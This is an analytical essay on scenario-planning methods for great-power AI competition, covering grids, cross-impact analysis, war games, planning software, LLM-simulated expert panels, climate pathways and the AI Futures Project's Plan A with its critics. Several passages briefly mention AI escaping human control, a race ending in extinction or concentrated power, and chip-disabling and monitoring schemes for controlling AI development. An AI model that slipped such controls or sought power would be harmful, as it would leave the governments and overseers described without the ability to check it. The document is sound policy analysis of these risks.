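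One axis was political and economic alignment, which covered both trade and the strength of international institutions. The other was adaptive capacity, or how well societies cope with change. The team associated this capacity with education, trust and the free flow of ideas.

| World | Alignment | Adaptive capacity | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clever Together | Strong | High | A flood in New York shocks governments into a global carbon market, and the UN gains authority |
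| Lock Step | Strong | Low | Influenza kills 8 million people in 2012, and governments keep the powers they took to fight it |
| Smart Scramble | Weak | High | A long recession cuts off aid and trade, and communities devise local solutions that rarely spread |
| Hack Attack | Weak | Low | Repeated disasters bankrupt governments, and criminals and counterfeiters thrive |

A grid needs little more than a workshop and a good facilitator. Its four scenarios are easy to remember and are sure to differ on two questions the participants thought important. These advantages matter if the purpose is to get busy officials talking.

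Critics object mainly that a grid includes too few factors. Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that workshop participants consider only the factors they have time for and often build scenarios on the two that seem most uncertain, which leaves some futures unexplored. They add that participants may favour futures that feel familiar or stay close to the first assumption they encounter. Fifteen uncertainties make 105 possible pairs, and choosing a different pair would have produced a different set of scenarios.

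The factors that participants reject also tend to reappear in the scenarios without acknowledgment. One of the rejected uncertainties was how often disasters and epidemics strike. In Hack Attack they strike constantly, while in Smart Scramble the writers remark that, luckily, no big shock occurred. Some of the difference between the two worlds therefore comes from the writers' decision to give only one of them frequent disasters, though a reader would naturally attribute it to adaptive capacity, since both worlds have weak alignment.

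Writers who use a grid must also fill every quadrant, even if they have no convincing story for it. Lock Step is in a quadrant with strong alignment, yet in that story Russia and India impose their own standards on encryption products, the United States and the European Union retaliate, and governments wall off national sections of the internet.

For anyone interested in great powers, the most serious problem is that the alignment axis combines trade with institutions, so no scenario can have heavy trade and weak institutions. The 15 uncertainties also did not include a separate question about rivalry. The closest one had weak international relationships and barriers to cooperation at one end, and strong relationships and more supranational cooperation at the other. The team assumed there would be several major powers but never asked whether they would be enemies, and the scenarios could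 not combine intense rivalry with strong institutions.

The new grid, with rivalry on one axis and institutions on the other, fixes that omission but leaves out who can build frontier AI and whether anyone can verify a treaty. Either factor could determine which quadrant the world ends up in.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis keeps all the factors and discards inconsistent combinations of them. The analyst lists the factors, gives each a few possible states, and checks each pair of states from different factors. If two states cannot occur together, the analyst discards every combination that contains both. Each remaining combination is a candidate scenario.

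A small example for AI might use four factors:

- The frontier is *contested*, with at least two countries close enough to hope for the lead, or *uncontested*.
- Verification technology is *weak* or *strong*, depending on whether inspectors can confirm that a country is keeping to a limit.
- Rivalry between the great powers is *intense* or *managed*.
- Institutions are *bloc-based* or *global*.

Four uncertainties with two outcomes each allow 16 combinations and give the analyst 24 pairs of outcomes to check for consistency. Ruling out intense rivalry alongside global institutions removes four combinations and leaves 12. The GLOBE team made a similar exclusion when it ruled out a superpower split alongside fluid relations among governments.

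The method remains practical when there are many factors. A dozen factors with two possible states each have 4,096 combinations but only 264 pairs of states, which a small group could discuss in a few days. Each pair that the group rules out can remove up to 1,024 combinations. The group also records its judgements, so a critic who objects to the final set of scenarios can find the judgement that led to it and dispute it.

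The judgements are crude, however, because an analyst has to call each pair possible or impossible, and most of the interesting pairs are difficult but possible. If analysts are strict, they will delete scenarios that might happen, but if they are lenient, they will have hundreds left and no guidance on which to write up.

Checking pairs can also miss a conflict among three factors. Suppose that hostile powers can keep a global agreement only if they can verify it, while friendly powers can keep one even if they can't. Then any two of intense rivalry, global institutions and weak verification can plausibly occur together, but all three cannot. Since a pairwise check rules out none of the pairs, it leaves the implausible combination in the set of scenarios.

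### Cross-impact balance analysis

Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, replaces the yes-or-no judgement with a score for how strongly one outcome pushes another. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, set out the steps:

1. Choose the factors and their possible states.
2. Score how far each state promotes or hinders each state of every other factor, from −3 to +3.
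3. Take a combination. For each factor, add up the scores that each of its possible states receives from the rest of the combination.
4. Keep the combination if every factor is already in the state with the highest total. Ties count as a pass.

A combination that passes supports itself, since nothing in it pushes any factor to change.

The four factors above serve as an example: the frontier (C), verification (V), rivalry (R) and institutions (I). Each takes the value −1 or +1, with −1 for a contested frontier, weak verification, intense rivalry and bloc-based institutions. The analyst sets the values of C and V, which R and I do not affect.

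Rivalry takes the sign of 2C + I. The state of the frontier therefore pushes it twice as hard as institutions do. Two rules for institutions are worth comparing:

- Under a *verification-led* rule, I takes the sign of 2V + R. Governments build global institutions mainly when they can check on one another.
- Under a *rivalry-led* rule, I takes the sign of 2R + V. Governments build them mainly when they get on.

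One combination has a contested frontier (C = −1), strong verification (V = +1), intense rivalry (R = −1) and global institutions (I = +1). Rivalry stays intense under either rule, because 2C + I = −2 + 1 = −1. Institutions stay global under the verification-led rule, because 2V + R = 2 − 1 = +1, so the combination survives. Under the rivalry-led rule, 2R + V = −2 + 1 = −1, so institutions would split into blocs and the combination fails.

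Checking all 16 combinations this way leaves four under each rule, one for each setting of the frontier and verification.

| Frontier | Verification | Survivor under the verification-led rule | Survivor under the rivalry-led rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | Weak | Intense rivalry, bloc-based institutions | Intense rivalry, bloc-based institutions |
| Contested | Strong | Intense rivalry, global institutions | Intense rivalry, bloc-based institutions |
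| Uncontested | Weak | Managed rivalry, bloc-based institutions | Managed rivalry, global institutions |
| Uncontested | Strong | Managed rivalry, global institutions | Managed rivalry, global institutions |

The verification-led and rivalry-led rules contain the same factors, and in both, rivalry makes global institutions harder to sustain. They differ only in whether the ability to verify or hostility has more weight. The verification-led rule produces scenarios in all four quadrants of the rivalry and institutions grid. The rivalry-led rule produces scenarios in only two, so the two axes reduce to a single line from conflict to harmony.

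Two analysts who disagree about whether intense rivals can share global institutions can therefore debate those two weights instead of the quadrant. The Cold War test ban left out the tests that were hardest to detect, which suggests that verification should have a substantial weight. The 1972 agreements had only two members each, so they offer less support for the idea that such rivals can share global institutions.

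Weighting verification and rivalry equally gives a third result. If I takes the sign of V + R, the total is zero whenever verification and rivalry push in opposite directions, and a tie allows either kind of institution. Six combinations then remain, and they fill all four quadrants. Intense rivalry appears with global institutions only when verification is strong, so the scoring excludes the three-way conflict that striking out pairs could not exclude.

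Because the scenarios depend so much on the weights, an analyst should test them. Ross and Ross give each score a confidence level from 1 to 5, then redraw the scores at random many times, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for the least confident scores and 0.2 for the most confident. Suppose an analyst gives verification a weight of 2 and rivalry a weight of 1, with the lowest confidence in both and everything else fixed. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, verification keeps the larger weight in about 68% of draws, and the quadrant that combines intense rivalry with global institutions stays in the set in those draws. If the weights are swapped, it stays in about 32% of the time. In neither case does the analyst have good grounds for leaving the quadrant out. At the highest confidence, the figures would be close to 100% and zero.

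A combination that fails the test may still occur for a while. Suppose the rivalry-led rule is correct, verification is strong, and the world starts with an uncontested frontier, managed rivalry and global institutions. Then a second country catches up. If all the factors move at the same time, each to the state that the others support, rivalry becomes intense in the first round while institutions are still global. The institutions split into blocs in the second round. The calculation doesn't specify the length of a round, and international organisations can last for decades after the conditions that produced them have ended. A set of scenarios for the next five years might therefore need to include intense rivalry with global institutions, even if a set for the next thirty years did not.

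The method takes a lot of work. Ross and Ross used 15 factors with three states each, which requires 1,890 scores and allows more than 14 million combinations. They also warn that a self-supporting combination can still make a poor story, because its parts may each fit the scores yet be hard to justify when read together.

Treating the frontier and verification as external factors is also a strong assumption. Governments that want a treaty will fund better ways to verify it, and hostile governments will contest a frontier they might otherwise have left to others. Including these influences could change which combinations are ruled out.

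### Role-play

Morphological and cross-impact methods describe end states, and someone still has to work out the events that lead to them. In a role-playing exercise, the players create those events by reacting to one another.

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Most games had 8 to 12 players. The teams move through a tree of AI technologies towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

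Each turn represents two years. In each turn, every team commits to at most two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. A team may keep its policy actions or its research secret. A facilitator then resolves all the moves together, rolling dice where the outcome is uncertain. Scores track each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. Each team has its own victory conditions, but under some conditions everybody loses. A team that deploys the most advanced AI must roll dice to find out whether that AI is safe.

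The teams usually formed national blocs. Players for China and the Chinese company often sat together and planned as one team, although nobody had told them to. Teams often stole research. In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked the leading one to stop it from finishing first. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, came up often, but cutting off its chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to build the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one usually broke the agreement.

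No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew the risks well, and those playing companies had often lectured governments about them in earlier turns.

Some of these results follow from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so the frequency of races in it is weak evidence about the world. They also told players that the difficulty of breaking an agreement depended on how much effort had gone into verification. That builds in something close to the verification-led rule, so the game can't test whether the rule is true. Players on the last turn also have less reason to be cautious than a real government would, because the game ends before they face the consequences of gambling with a dangerous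 system.

The three facilitators helped design the game, adjudicated the moves and wrote the paper, and acknowledge that this may cause bias. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. The players were also unusual: at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The paper leaves out games played with a "policy tree", a list of ready-made policies that the designers added in 2023. Its finding that government players were slow and unimaginative therefore comes only from games in which they had to invent their own policies.

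Role-play is most useful for finding sequences of events that no one had thought of. Late in these games, one bloc surprisingly often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. A single successful theft could then reverse their positions in the AI race within a turn. Scenarios that hold the gap between the two countries fixed cannot include this, and most grids would leave it out. A writer can take such a sequence from a game and judge its plausibility separately, without treating its frequency among 43 groups of players as evidence of its likelihood.

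### Scenarios from a planning program

A computer can search for sequences of events much faster than players can act them out. Polyscene, the program that Abdelwahed and colleagues describe, treats scenario building as a planning problem. Unlike ordinary planning software, which looks for steps that lead to a goal, Polyscene looks for every distinct ending that a limited number of events can reach. It returns one story for each ending.

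The user first lists the actors, what they want, the actions open to them and the conditions each action requires. The user then chooses the questions that distinguish one ending from another, and a script reads the starting position from data. The program rejects stories that contradict themselves or change nothing the user cares about. It also rejects unmotivated actions. Each action must benefit the actor, respond to an action aimed at the actor, or prepare for a later step that does one of these. Polyscene does not rank stories, so familiar futures get no advantage, whereas an earlier IBM system favoured the stories with the most likely steps.

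The main test case covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Each ending specified which of the 15 pairs of countries were at war, which allows 32,768 possible endings. Polyscene had 65 types of action, from public statements to attacks, and took the starting position of 1 January 2021 from a database of world news. A country could attack another only after earlier pressure between them. With a limit of five events, Polyscene found eight endings in 8.4 seconds on a laptop.

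Five pairs of countries were at war in at least one of the eight stories. Three of those pairs had fought in reality by 1 January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine had not, and neither had Russia and the United States. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every story had gone to war by then.

That is a good score, but Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote the model after the wars had happened, so it is not a forecast made in 2021. They offer the comparison as an illustration, not as a standalone test. They counted any exchange of strikes as a war, including the three-day exchange between Iran and the United States in June 2025. They counted a pair as already at war at the start only if there were at least 280 reported uses of force in each direction within a week.

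The scenarios' endings were also more accurate than the paths leading to them. In the scenario that ends with only Iran and the United States at war, Iran masses its forces and strikes first. In reality, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran responded by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. A planner who relied on that scenario would have watched for the wrong warning signs.

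Polyscene also missed two of the three overlaps between wars. It found a future in which Iran was fighting both Israel and the United States, but none in which either of those wars coincided with the war between Russia and Ukraine. The limit of five events was too low. Raising it to seven increased the number of endings from eight to 11, and in one of the new endings the Russia-Ukraine war coincided with the war between Iran and the United States.

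A low limit favours outcomes that happen quickly. In a second case study, on shipping routes, the program found that ships might divert from the Suez Canal but not that European factories might stop for lack of parts, as several did in January 2024. A stoppage took more than five events in the model, because factories first had to use up their stock while deliveries were late. In AI governance scenarios, the same limit could produce plenty of sabotage and very few treaties, since a verified treaty needs talks, a draft, ratification and inspectors. Users would have to raise the limit or count a whole negotiation as one event, and either choice would affect the results.

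The program can return only what its users have modelled. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across the country by rail. The shipping model had no railway, so no story could include one. For wars, Abdelwahed and colleagues could take their actions from an established classification of international events. They had none for shipping, so they assembled the actions from several sources and decided themselves what each would require and change. A model of AI governance would probably need similar work, because an event list made for conventional diplomacy is unlikely to distinguish the theft of model weights from other spying.

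### Simulated expert panels

Another approach uses a language model in place of the experts. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that scenarios drafted directly by such models read smoothly but are often inconsistent. Ross and Ross partly avoid this problem by asking the model for judgements and using a cross-impact calculation to check consistency.

One model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts who discussed Germany's energy transition. The experts were instructed to argue, record dissent and not agree too quickly, but they had to end each item with a single answer. The panel chose the 15 factors, defined their states and scored every influence. A program then ran the result 10,000 times, with random changes to the scores and random shocks along the way. A panel of ten simulated stakeholders, including industry and labour, chose one path from the results, and three more simulated experts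 turned that path into numbers for energy models.

The main attractions of this approach are its speed and low cost. Ross and Ross say that it can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, and that organisations unable to afford a workshop could use it. They also kept more than 250,000 words of discussion, so a reader can look up the argument behind any score. Human panels seldom leave such a record. Ross and Ross add that dominant members can sway a panel and that dissent often goes undocumented.

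The quality of the scores is much less clear. The paper reports no comparison with a human panel answering the same questions. The same model played all five experts, so their agreement does not represent five independent opinions. If the model has learned the common view that the United States and China are locked in a race, its answers as both the diplomat and the engineer will reflect that view. Ross and Ross suggest that different models could play the different experts, which might help, though models trained on similar text could share the same mistakes.

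The finished story can look better reasoned than it is. In the path that the simulated stakeholders chose, German climate policy tightens in 2045, during the country's final effort to reach its target. This tightening came from a random draw in the program, not from anything the experts had argued. Ross and Ross caution that causal language in such a story is an interpretation. In a scenario about great powers, the equivalent might be a sudden improvement in relations between Washington and Beijing, and readers would want to know whether anyone had given a reason for it.

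A team can still use a simulated panel without trusting it much. The panel could fill in the hundreds of scores that make little difference, and the team could use the calculation to find the few that determine whether a quadrant exists. In the four-factor example, those few are the scores for how strongly verification and rivalry affect institutions, and the team could ask diplomats and arms inspectors about only those two.

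## Extending scenarios over several decades

A combination such as intense great-power rivalry alongside global institutions describes the world at one moment. That is enough for scenarios of 2030, because few of the conditions behind them will change in four years. For scenarios of 2050 or 2100, the writer also has to explain how long each condition lasts and what replaces it.

### What a longer horizon changes

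A scenario's assumptions become less reliable the further it extends into the future. The GLOBE team could treat the population of 2035 as largely settled, but most of the people who will be alive in 2100 have not been born yet. Similarly, an AI scenario for 2030 can assume that Taiwan makes most advanced chips, but one for 2050 can't, because the United States and China are both paying to build the industry at home.

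The list of great powers may change as well. In 1976, an analyst looking fifty years ahead would have begun with the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and America's main rival is now China, whose economy in 1976 was smaller than Italy's. Institutions can also disappear, so a writer who includes WAICO in a scenario for 2100 should explain why it survived.

The main problem with extending scenarios over several decades is that their axis values stay fixed. If, for illustration, intense rivalry had a 5% chance of ending in any given year, the chance of it lasting without a break from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 would be 0.95⁴, or 81%. That chance would fall to 29% for 2050 and 2% for 2100. A scenario of unbroken intense rivalry would therefore be sensible for 2030 but hard to justify for 2100.

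One remedy is to divide the period into stages and give each axis a value for each stage. With four quadrants, three stages allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 paths. The analyst can drop many of these, such as those in which a global agency appears sooner than governments could negotiate one.

How far ahead to look depends on the decision. An official licensing this year's chips for export needs to look only a few years ahead, because newer chips will soon replace them. A diplomat drafting the founding treaty of an AI agency needs to look decades ahead, because the agency's voting rules may outlast the governments that agreed to them.

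### From stories to numbers in climate research

Climate researchers have the most experience with long horizons, because the carbon dioxide people emit today will still affect temperatures in 2100. The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), by the UN's climate science body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), presented 40 scenarios in four families. The families differ in whether people put economic growth or the environment first, and in whether the world's regions integrate or develop separately. Six modelling groups quantified the storylines behind the families. The report assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, and none of them assumes new climate policy.

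| Scenario | World | People in 2100 | World output in 2100 (1990 dollars) | Carbon per dollar | Carbon from fossil fuels in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1B | Global, growth first | 7.1 billion | $529 trillion | 25 g | 13.1 billion tonnes |
| A2 | Regional, growth first | 15.1 billion | $243 trillion | 119 g | 28.9 billion tonnes |
| B1 | Global, environment first | 7.0 billion | $328 trillion | 16 g | 5.2 billion tonnes |
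| B2 | Regional, environment first | 10.4 billion | $235 trillion | 59 g | 13.8 billion tonnes |

Multiplying the columns for population, income per person and carbon released per dollar of income gives emissions. In A2, that is 15.1 billion people × $16,100 × 119 grams, or 28.9 billion tonnes. These three figures follow from A2's story, in which regions keep to themselves and share little technology, so incomes grow slowly and energy stays dirty, while birth rates in poor countries take longer to fall. A2 therefore emits more than twice as much carbon as A1B, although its economy is less than half the size.

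Researchers introduced a new generation of scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, in 2017. *Monitoring Sustainable Global Development Along Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Wan, Clark and colleagues, 2023) lists the five pathways: Sustainability, Middle of the Road, Regional Rivalry, Inequality, and Fossil-fueled Development. The projections run to 2100. By 2020, more than 1,370 studies had used the pathways.

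In Regional Rivalry, nationalism and worries about security lead governments to raise trade barriers and invest less in education and technology. Demographers assumed that weaker schooling would lead to higher birth rates and projected 12.6 billion people in 2100, compared with about 7 billion in Sustainability. Economists assumed that skills and technology would spread slowly and projected an average income of about $20,000 in 2005 dollars, compared with about $140,000 in Fossil-fueled Development. Researchers then projected emissions using integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and land use together.

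A climate model converts emissions into temperatures. *Uncertainty Quantification in Portfolio Temperature Alignment* (Weichel, Zinovev and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple one that splits each year's carbon dioxide into four portions, which leave the atmosphere at different speeds. Even this model has 20 parameters, and the historical record is too short to determine a single value for each.

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways leave climate policy out of their stories so that researchers can add the same target to each one. Riahi and colleagues' 2017 overview of the pathways reported that none of the modelling teams that tried could find a way to hold warming to about 2°C in Regional Rivalry. People planning AI treaties would like to be able to run the same kind of test.

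AI governance has the narratives but lacks most of the later steps. A writer could begin a similar multiplication, since the computing power used for training equals spending times computation per dollar. But no accepted formula converts computing power into capabilities, or capabilities into the probability that people lose control of a system. There is also no common unit of harm comparable to a tonne of carbon. Researchers can't tune their models against history as climate modellers do with more than a century of temperature records, because there is no record of great powers racing to build superintelligence. They also have no shared projections, so two teams describing a hostile 2050 may assume different numbers of chips and be unable to tell whether their conclusions differ because of the politics or the chips.

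Numerical measures can also leave out politics. Wan and colleagues scored how closely countries had followed each pathway between 2015 and 2022, and found Italy closest to Regional Rivalry. They based the scores on temperature, precipitation, methane, population and GDP, none of which measures rivalry between countries.

### A model of war to 2050

The Institute for Security Studies (ISS), a research organisation based in South Africa, has modelled great-power conflict quantitatively. Its African Futures and Innovation programme uses International Futures, a model from the University of Denver that links population, education, the economy, energy and government in more than 180 countries. The programme starts from a business-as-usual forecast and changes the assumptions to produce four scenarios: Sustainable World, Divided World, Growth World and World@War.

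World@War is the worst of the scenarios. Conflicts that begin in the Middle East or elsewhere follow one another, military spending and inequality rise, and Africa's income per person stagnates or falls. African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* reports the surprising result that war speeds up China's rise. At market exchange rates, China's economy in 2050 is 60% larger than America's in World@War, compared with 22% larger under business as usual.

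The figure of 1.60 is about 31% higher than 1.22, a gap that would arise if China's growth relative to America's were about 1.1 percentage points a year higher for 24 years. Small changes in the modellers' assumptions about wartime growth could therefore enlarge or remove it. The programme also concedes that World@War does not adequately account for AI outside human control, the danger that most distinguishes an AI war from other wars.

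The claim in the article's title rests on an argument separate from the model. The programme puts the American lead in AI at seven months, treats that as near parity, and argues that parity is probably a prerequisite for governing AI, as it was for nuclear weapons. But during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and the smaller Soviet arsenal restrained Washington because it could still destroy American cities. Near parity in AI does not by itself give either side that power, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues it makes a race more dangerous.

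### How UNIDIR built its scenarios for 2045

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) chose 2045, the UN's centenary, for a set of scenarios on international security. Its team relied on expert judgement instead of an economic model. Grand-Clément, in *International Security in 2045*, sets out the procedure:

1. The team recruited 15 core experts, and seven more joined for parts of the work.
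2. They listed 73 factors, from access to nuclear technology to trust in institutions.
3. Each expert scored how strongly every factor influenced every other, from 0 to 3. The team used the scores, some merging of similar factors and a vote to reduce the list to 20.
4. The team wrote three to five "projections" for each factor, meaning different ways it could turn out, and gave them no probabilities.
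5. The experts rated each pair of projections from 1 to 5 for whether the two could logically occur together, ignoring how likely that was.
6. Software grouped the most consistent combinations into five clusters, and the team wrote a story around each.

The 20 factors have 76 projections in total, which allow about 287 billion combinations, so the team could not have done the last step by hand. The earlier steps relied heavily on human judgement. On more than 2,200 of the 5,000 or so influence scores, the experts' ratings ranged from 0 to 3. The full group discussed 14 of these, and the project team settled the rest, consulting individual experts where necessary. Each expert still contributed about 28 hours over seven months.

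| Scenario | Great powers | Institutions and new weapons technology |
|---|---|---|
| War and Peace | Two blocs avoid fighting each other directly and wage proxy wars | Institutions are largely futile, and states turn new technologies into weapons |
| Waiting for Godot | Private actors matter more than states | No new rules, but hardly any new weapons either |
| Paradise Lost | Superpowers fight each other directly | The rules-based order has collapsed |
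| Fragmented Fault Lines | Several wary spheres of influence, seldom at war | Governments agree new rules on technology and build the weapons anyway |
| A Modern Utopia | Several spheres of influence that accept one another | Revived institutions keep new technologies from becoming weapons |

The last two scenarios have the same distribution of power but very different institutions, which supports treating the number of powers separately from how well they cooperate. The exercise is weaker evidence on whether good relations and strong rules go together, because the published list gives identical projections for states' commitment to a rules-based order and for relations between states. This may be a misprint, but if the experts scored that list, the two factors were bound to move together.

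None of the 20 factors is devoted to AI. The experts first met in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and held their workshop on consistency on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Grand-Clément acknowledges that current events shape such lists and suspects that health care was included in the final 20 because of the pandemic. War and Peace assumes that innovation has stalled worldwide, and anyone who uses it to think about AI today has to decide whether to keep that assumption.

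### Forecasts that move by decades

Like UNIDIR's experts, many others have misjudged the pace of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

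Definitions account for some of the disagreement. Forecasts for the two events are 69 years apart in the same survey, although a machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. However, wording does not explain why the dates became earlier, since forecasts have moved earlier across several methods and definitions.

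Newer forecasts give even earlier dates. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in July 2026 that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, in an interview published by 80,000 Hours (*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

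These shifts in forecasts can change what a set of scenarios is about. Suppose a team in 2022 had assumed that human-level AI would arrive in 2060 and had written scenarios for 2050. Every scenario would have described a world that did not yet have it. If the assumed date is 2047, 2050 falls three years after arrival, and if it is 2033, 2050 falls 17 years after. Population forecasts are not revised on a comparable scale, which is one reason climate researchers can work with fixed dates.

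Scenario writers can count years from the arrival of a capability instead of using calendar dates, or vary the arrival date between scenarios. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, not as single dates to plan around. They also suggest agreeing in advance on events that would force a revision. For example, if AI systems did more than half of AI research, planners would have to reconsider any scenario that assumed slow progress.

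### A recommended path to 2040

The exploratory scenarios from ISS and UNIDIR describe several futures without recommending a route to any of them. A recommended path starts with an outcome its writers want and describes, year by year, how to reach it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in 2025, forecast a race between companies to build superintelligence that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published on 9 July 2026 with an article in Axios, describes what its six authors think should happen instead.

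Plan A describes itself as primarily a recommendation, not its authors' best guess about the future. But they do intend the consequences it describes as predictions of what would happen if governments adopted it. They chose a detailed story because they think most AI policy proposals fall apart once somebody tries to write a plausible account of how they would succeed.

| Period | Events in Plan A |
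|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race. Training stops for about six months while engineers convert existing data centres so that they can serve customers but not train large models |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models in monitored data centres, under a ceiling that both governments raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Governments hold AI at the level of top human experts and set the systems to work on alignment |
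| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest |
| 2040 | Governments give AIs they trust the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. People would hardly feel the delay, since Plan A allows economies to double every year.

Verification begins with chips. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains that the few companies that design or make advanced AI chips are all in the two countries or in places those countries can influence. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory and trace old ones through sales records. The authors estimate that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Each government would then move its chips to licensed data centres that the other could audit. Kokotajlo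 puts the cost of the first monitoring hardware at under $10 billion. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) supports part of this. It found that governments could probably verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

Companies would also have to publish their research, including their training methods and a live record of what their research computers were doing. Conversations with customers would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly audits, because a company could break the rules between audits or disguise dangerous training as harmless work. If the research were published, rival companies and outside scientists would be watching all the time.

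The most unusual part of the plan is "mutually assured compute destruction". Two countries that are a year from superintelligence in 2029 and spend the next four years building data centres may be only a month away if the deal then collapses. The plan therefore calls for each government to be able to disable the other's new data centres. American chips might stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and vice versa. Alternatively, each country could build its data centres where the other could seize them without bombing a city. Kokotajlo's examples are American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

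On the two axes used for AI governance scenarios, Plan A combines deep distrust with strong verification, which the GLOBE team's rule would have excluded. Yet it creates no authority above the two governments. Each government regulates its own companies, monitors the other's, and objects when it sees something alarming.

### How the deal could decay

Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous system that they believe is safe. He considers this more likely than cheating, and thinks it would most probably happen in the first years, while regulators had little experience. The next most likely failure, in his view, is that the deal breaks down. The two governments would settle disputes case by case, and tensions could grow until they stopped sharing information. A war over Taiwan, even one unrelated to AI, could have the same effect. Each side would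 then suspect the other of racing and start racing too.

Alexander gives several reasons why the deal would weaken over time. Arms control agreements seldom last. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous models without a large data centre.

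A deal with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 57% chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040 but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty years. This is why Kokotajlo and his coauthors do not recommend their Plan S, a complete shutdown of frontier development. Kokotajlo says he would lean towards it if he became convinced that such agreements could hold for decades.

Kokotajlo expects that carrying out the threat of destruction would cause a significant economic loss at first, and a larger one as countries come to depend on the new data centres. A larger loss should discourage cheating, but it may also make a government reluctant to respond to anything short of a flagrant violation.

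He argues that a breakdown would leave the world no worse off than with no deal, since scientists would have learned more about AI in the meantime. That holds only if the destruction works. If it failed, the race would resume with far more computing power than before. The authors put the chance of governments adopting something like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if they do.

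### Objections and replies

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, opposing any arms control for AI. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects other responses to the scenario. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds it implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fears that researchers working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers and press ahead. He still sees value in trying Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down.

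*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the more specific criticism that Plan A explains in detail how governments would watch and punish each other but gives them no procedure for deciding what to allow. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at a rival's mercy without better rules for settling disputes. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include, that transparency without a procedure would still improve on the present, and that he would welcome a better design.

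The same critic thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but judging whether a dangerous AI was close would depend on experts who often disagree. A government might also trigger the destruction for an unrelated reason, such as expecting to suffer less because its economy relied less on AI chips. Kokotajlo's answer about procedures does not address this problem, which may be the harder one because a deterrent works only if both sides can tell what would set it off.

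The critic also questions whether China would sign. The authors expect Beijing to want a deal because it is behind in AI, but China leads in electricity, batteries, robots and much else, and may not believe that an AI lead of some months could be decisive. Kokotajlo conceded that this would undermine the argument that China would want a deal. He added that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want one.

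Monitoring equipment in every large data centre would also threaten privacy, because it would let governments read most of what people ask of AI. According to the critic, Plan A reserves at most 100,000 top-end chips for services that guarantee to keep no record, and allows up to 100 billion for services without that guarantee. Kokotajlo replied that the plan could work with far more private use, and that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or one government controlled AI. That comparison is fair, but he does not explain what would stop governments from dropping the privacy rules once the equipment was in place.

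Publishing research could also help a hidden project. The authors address this by having companies improve their models mainly with more computing power, which a small secret site could not match, and rely less on new algorithms, which anyone could copy. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that no branch of the story has the American government take over the AI companies, even though voters distrust them and the law might allow it.

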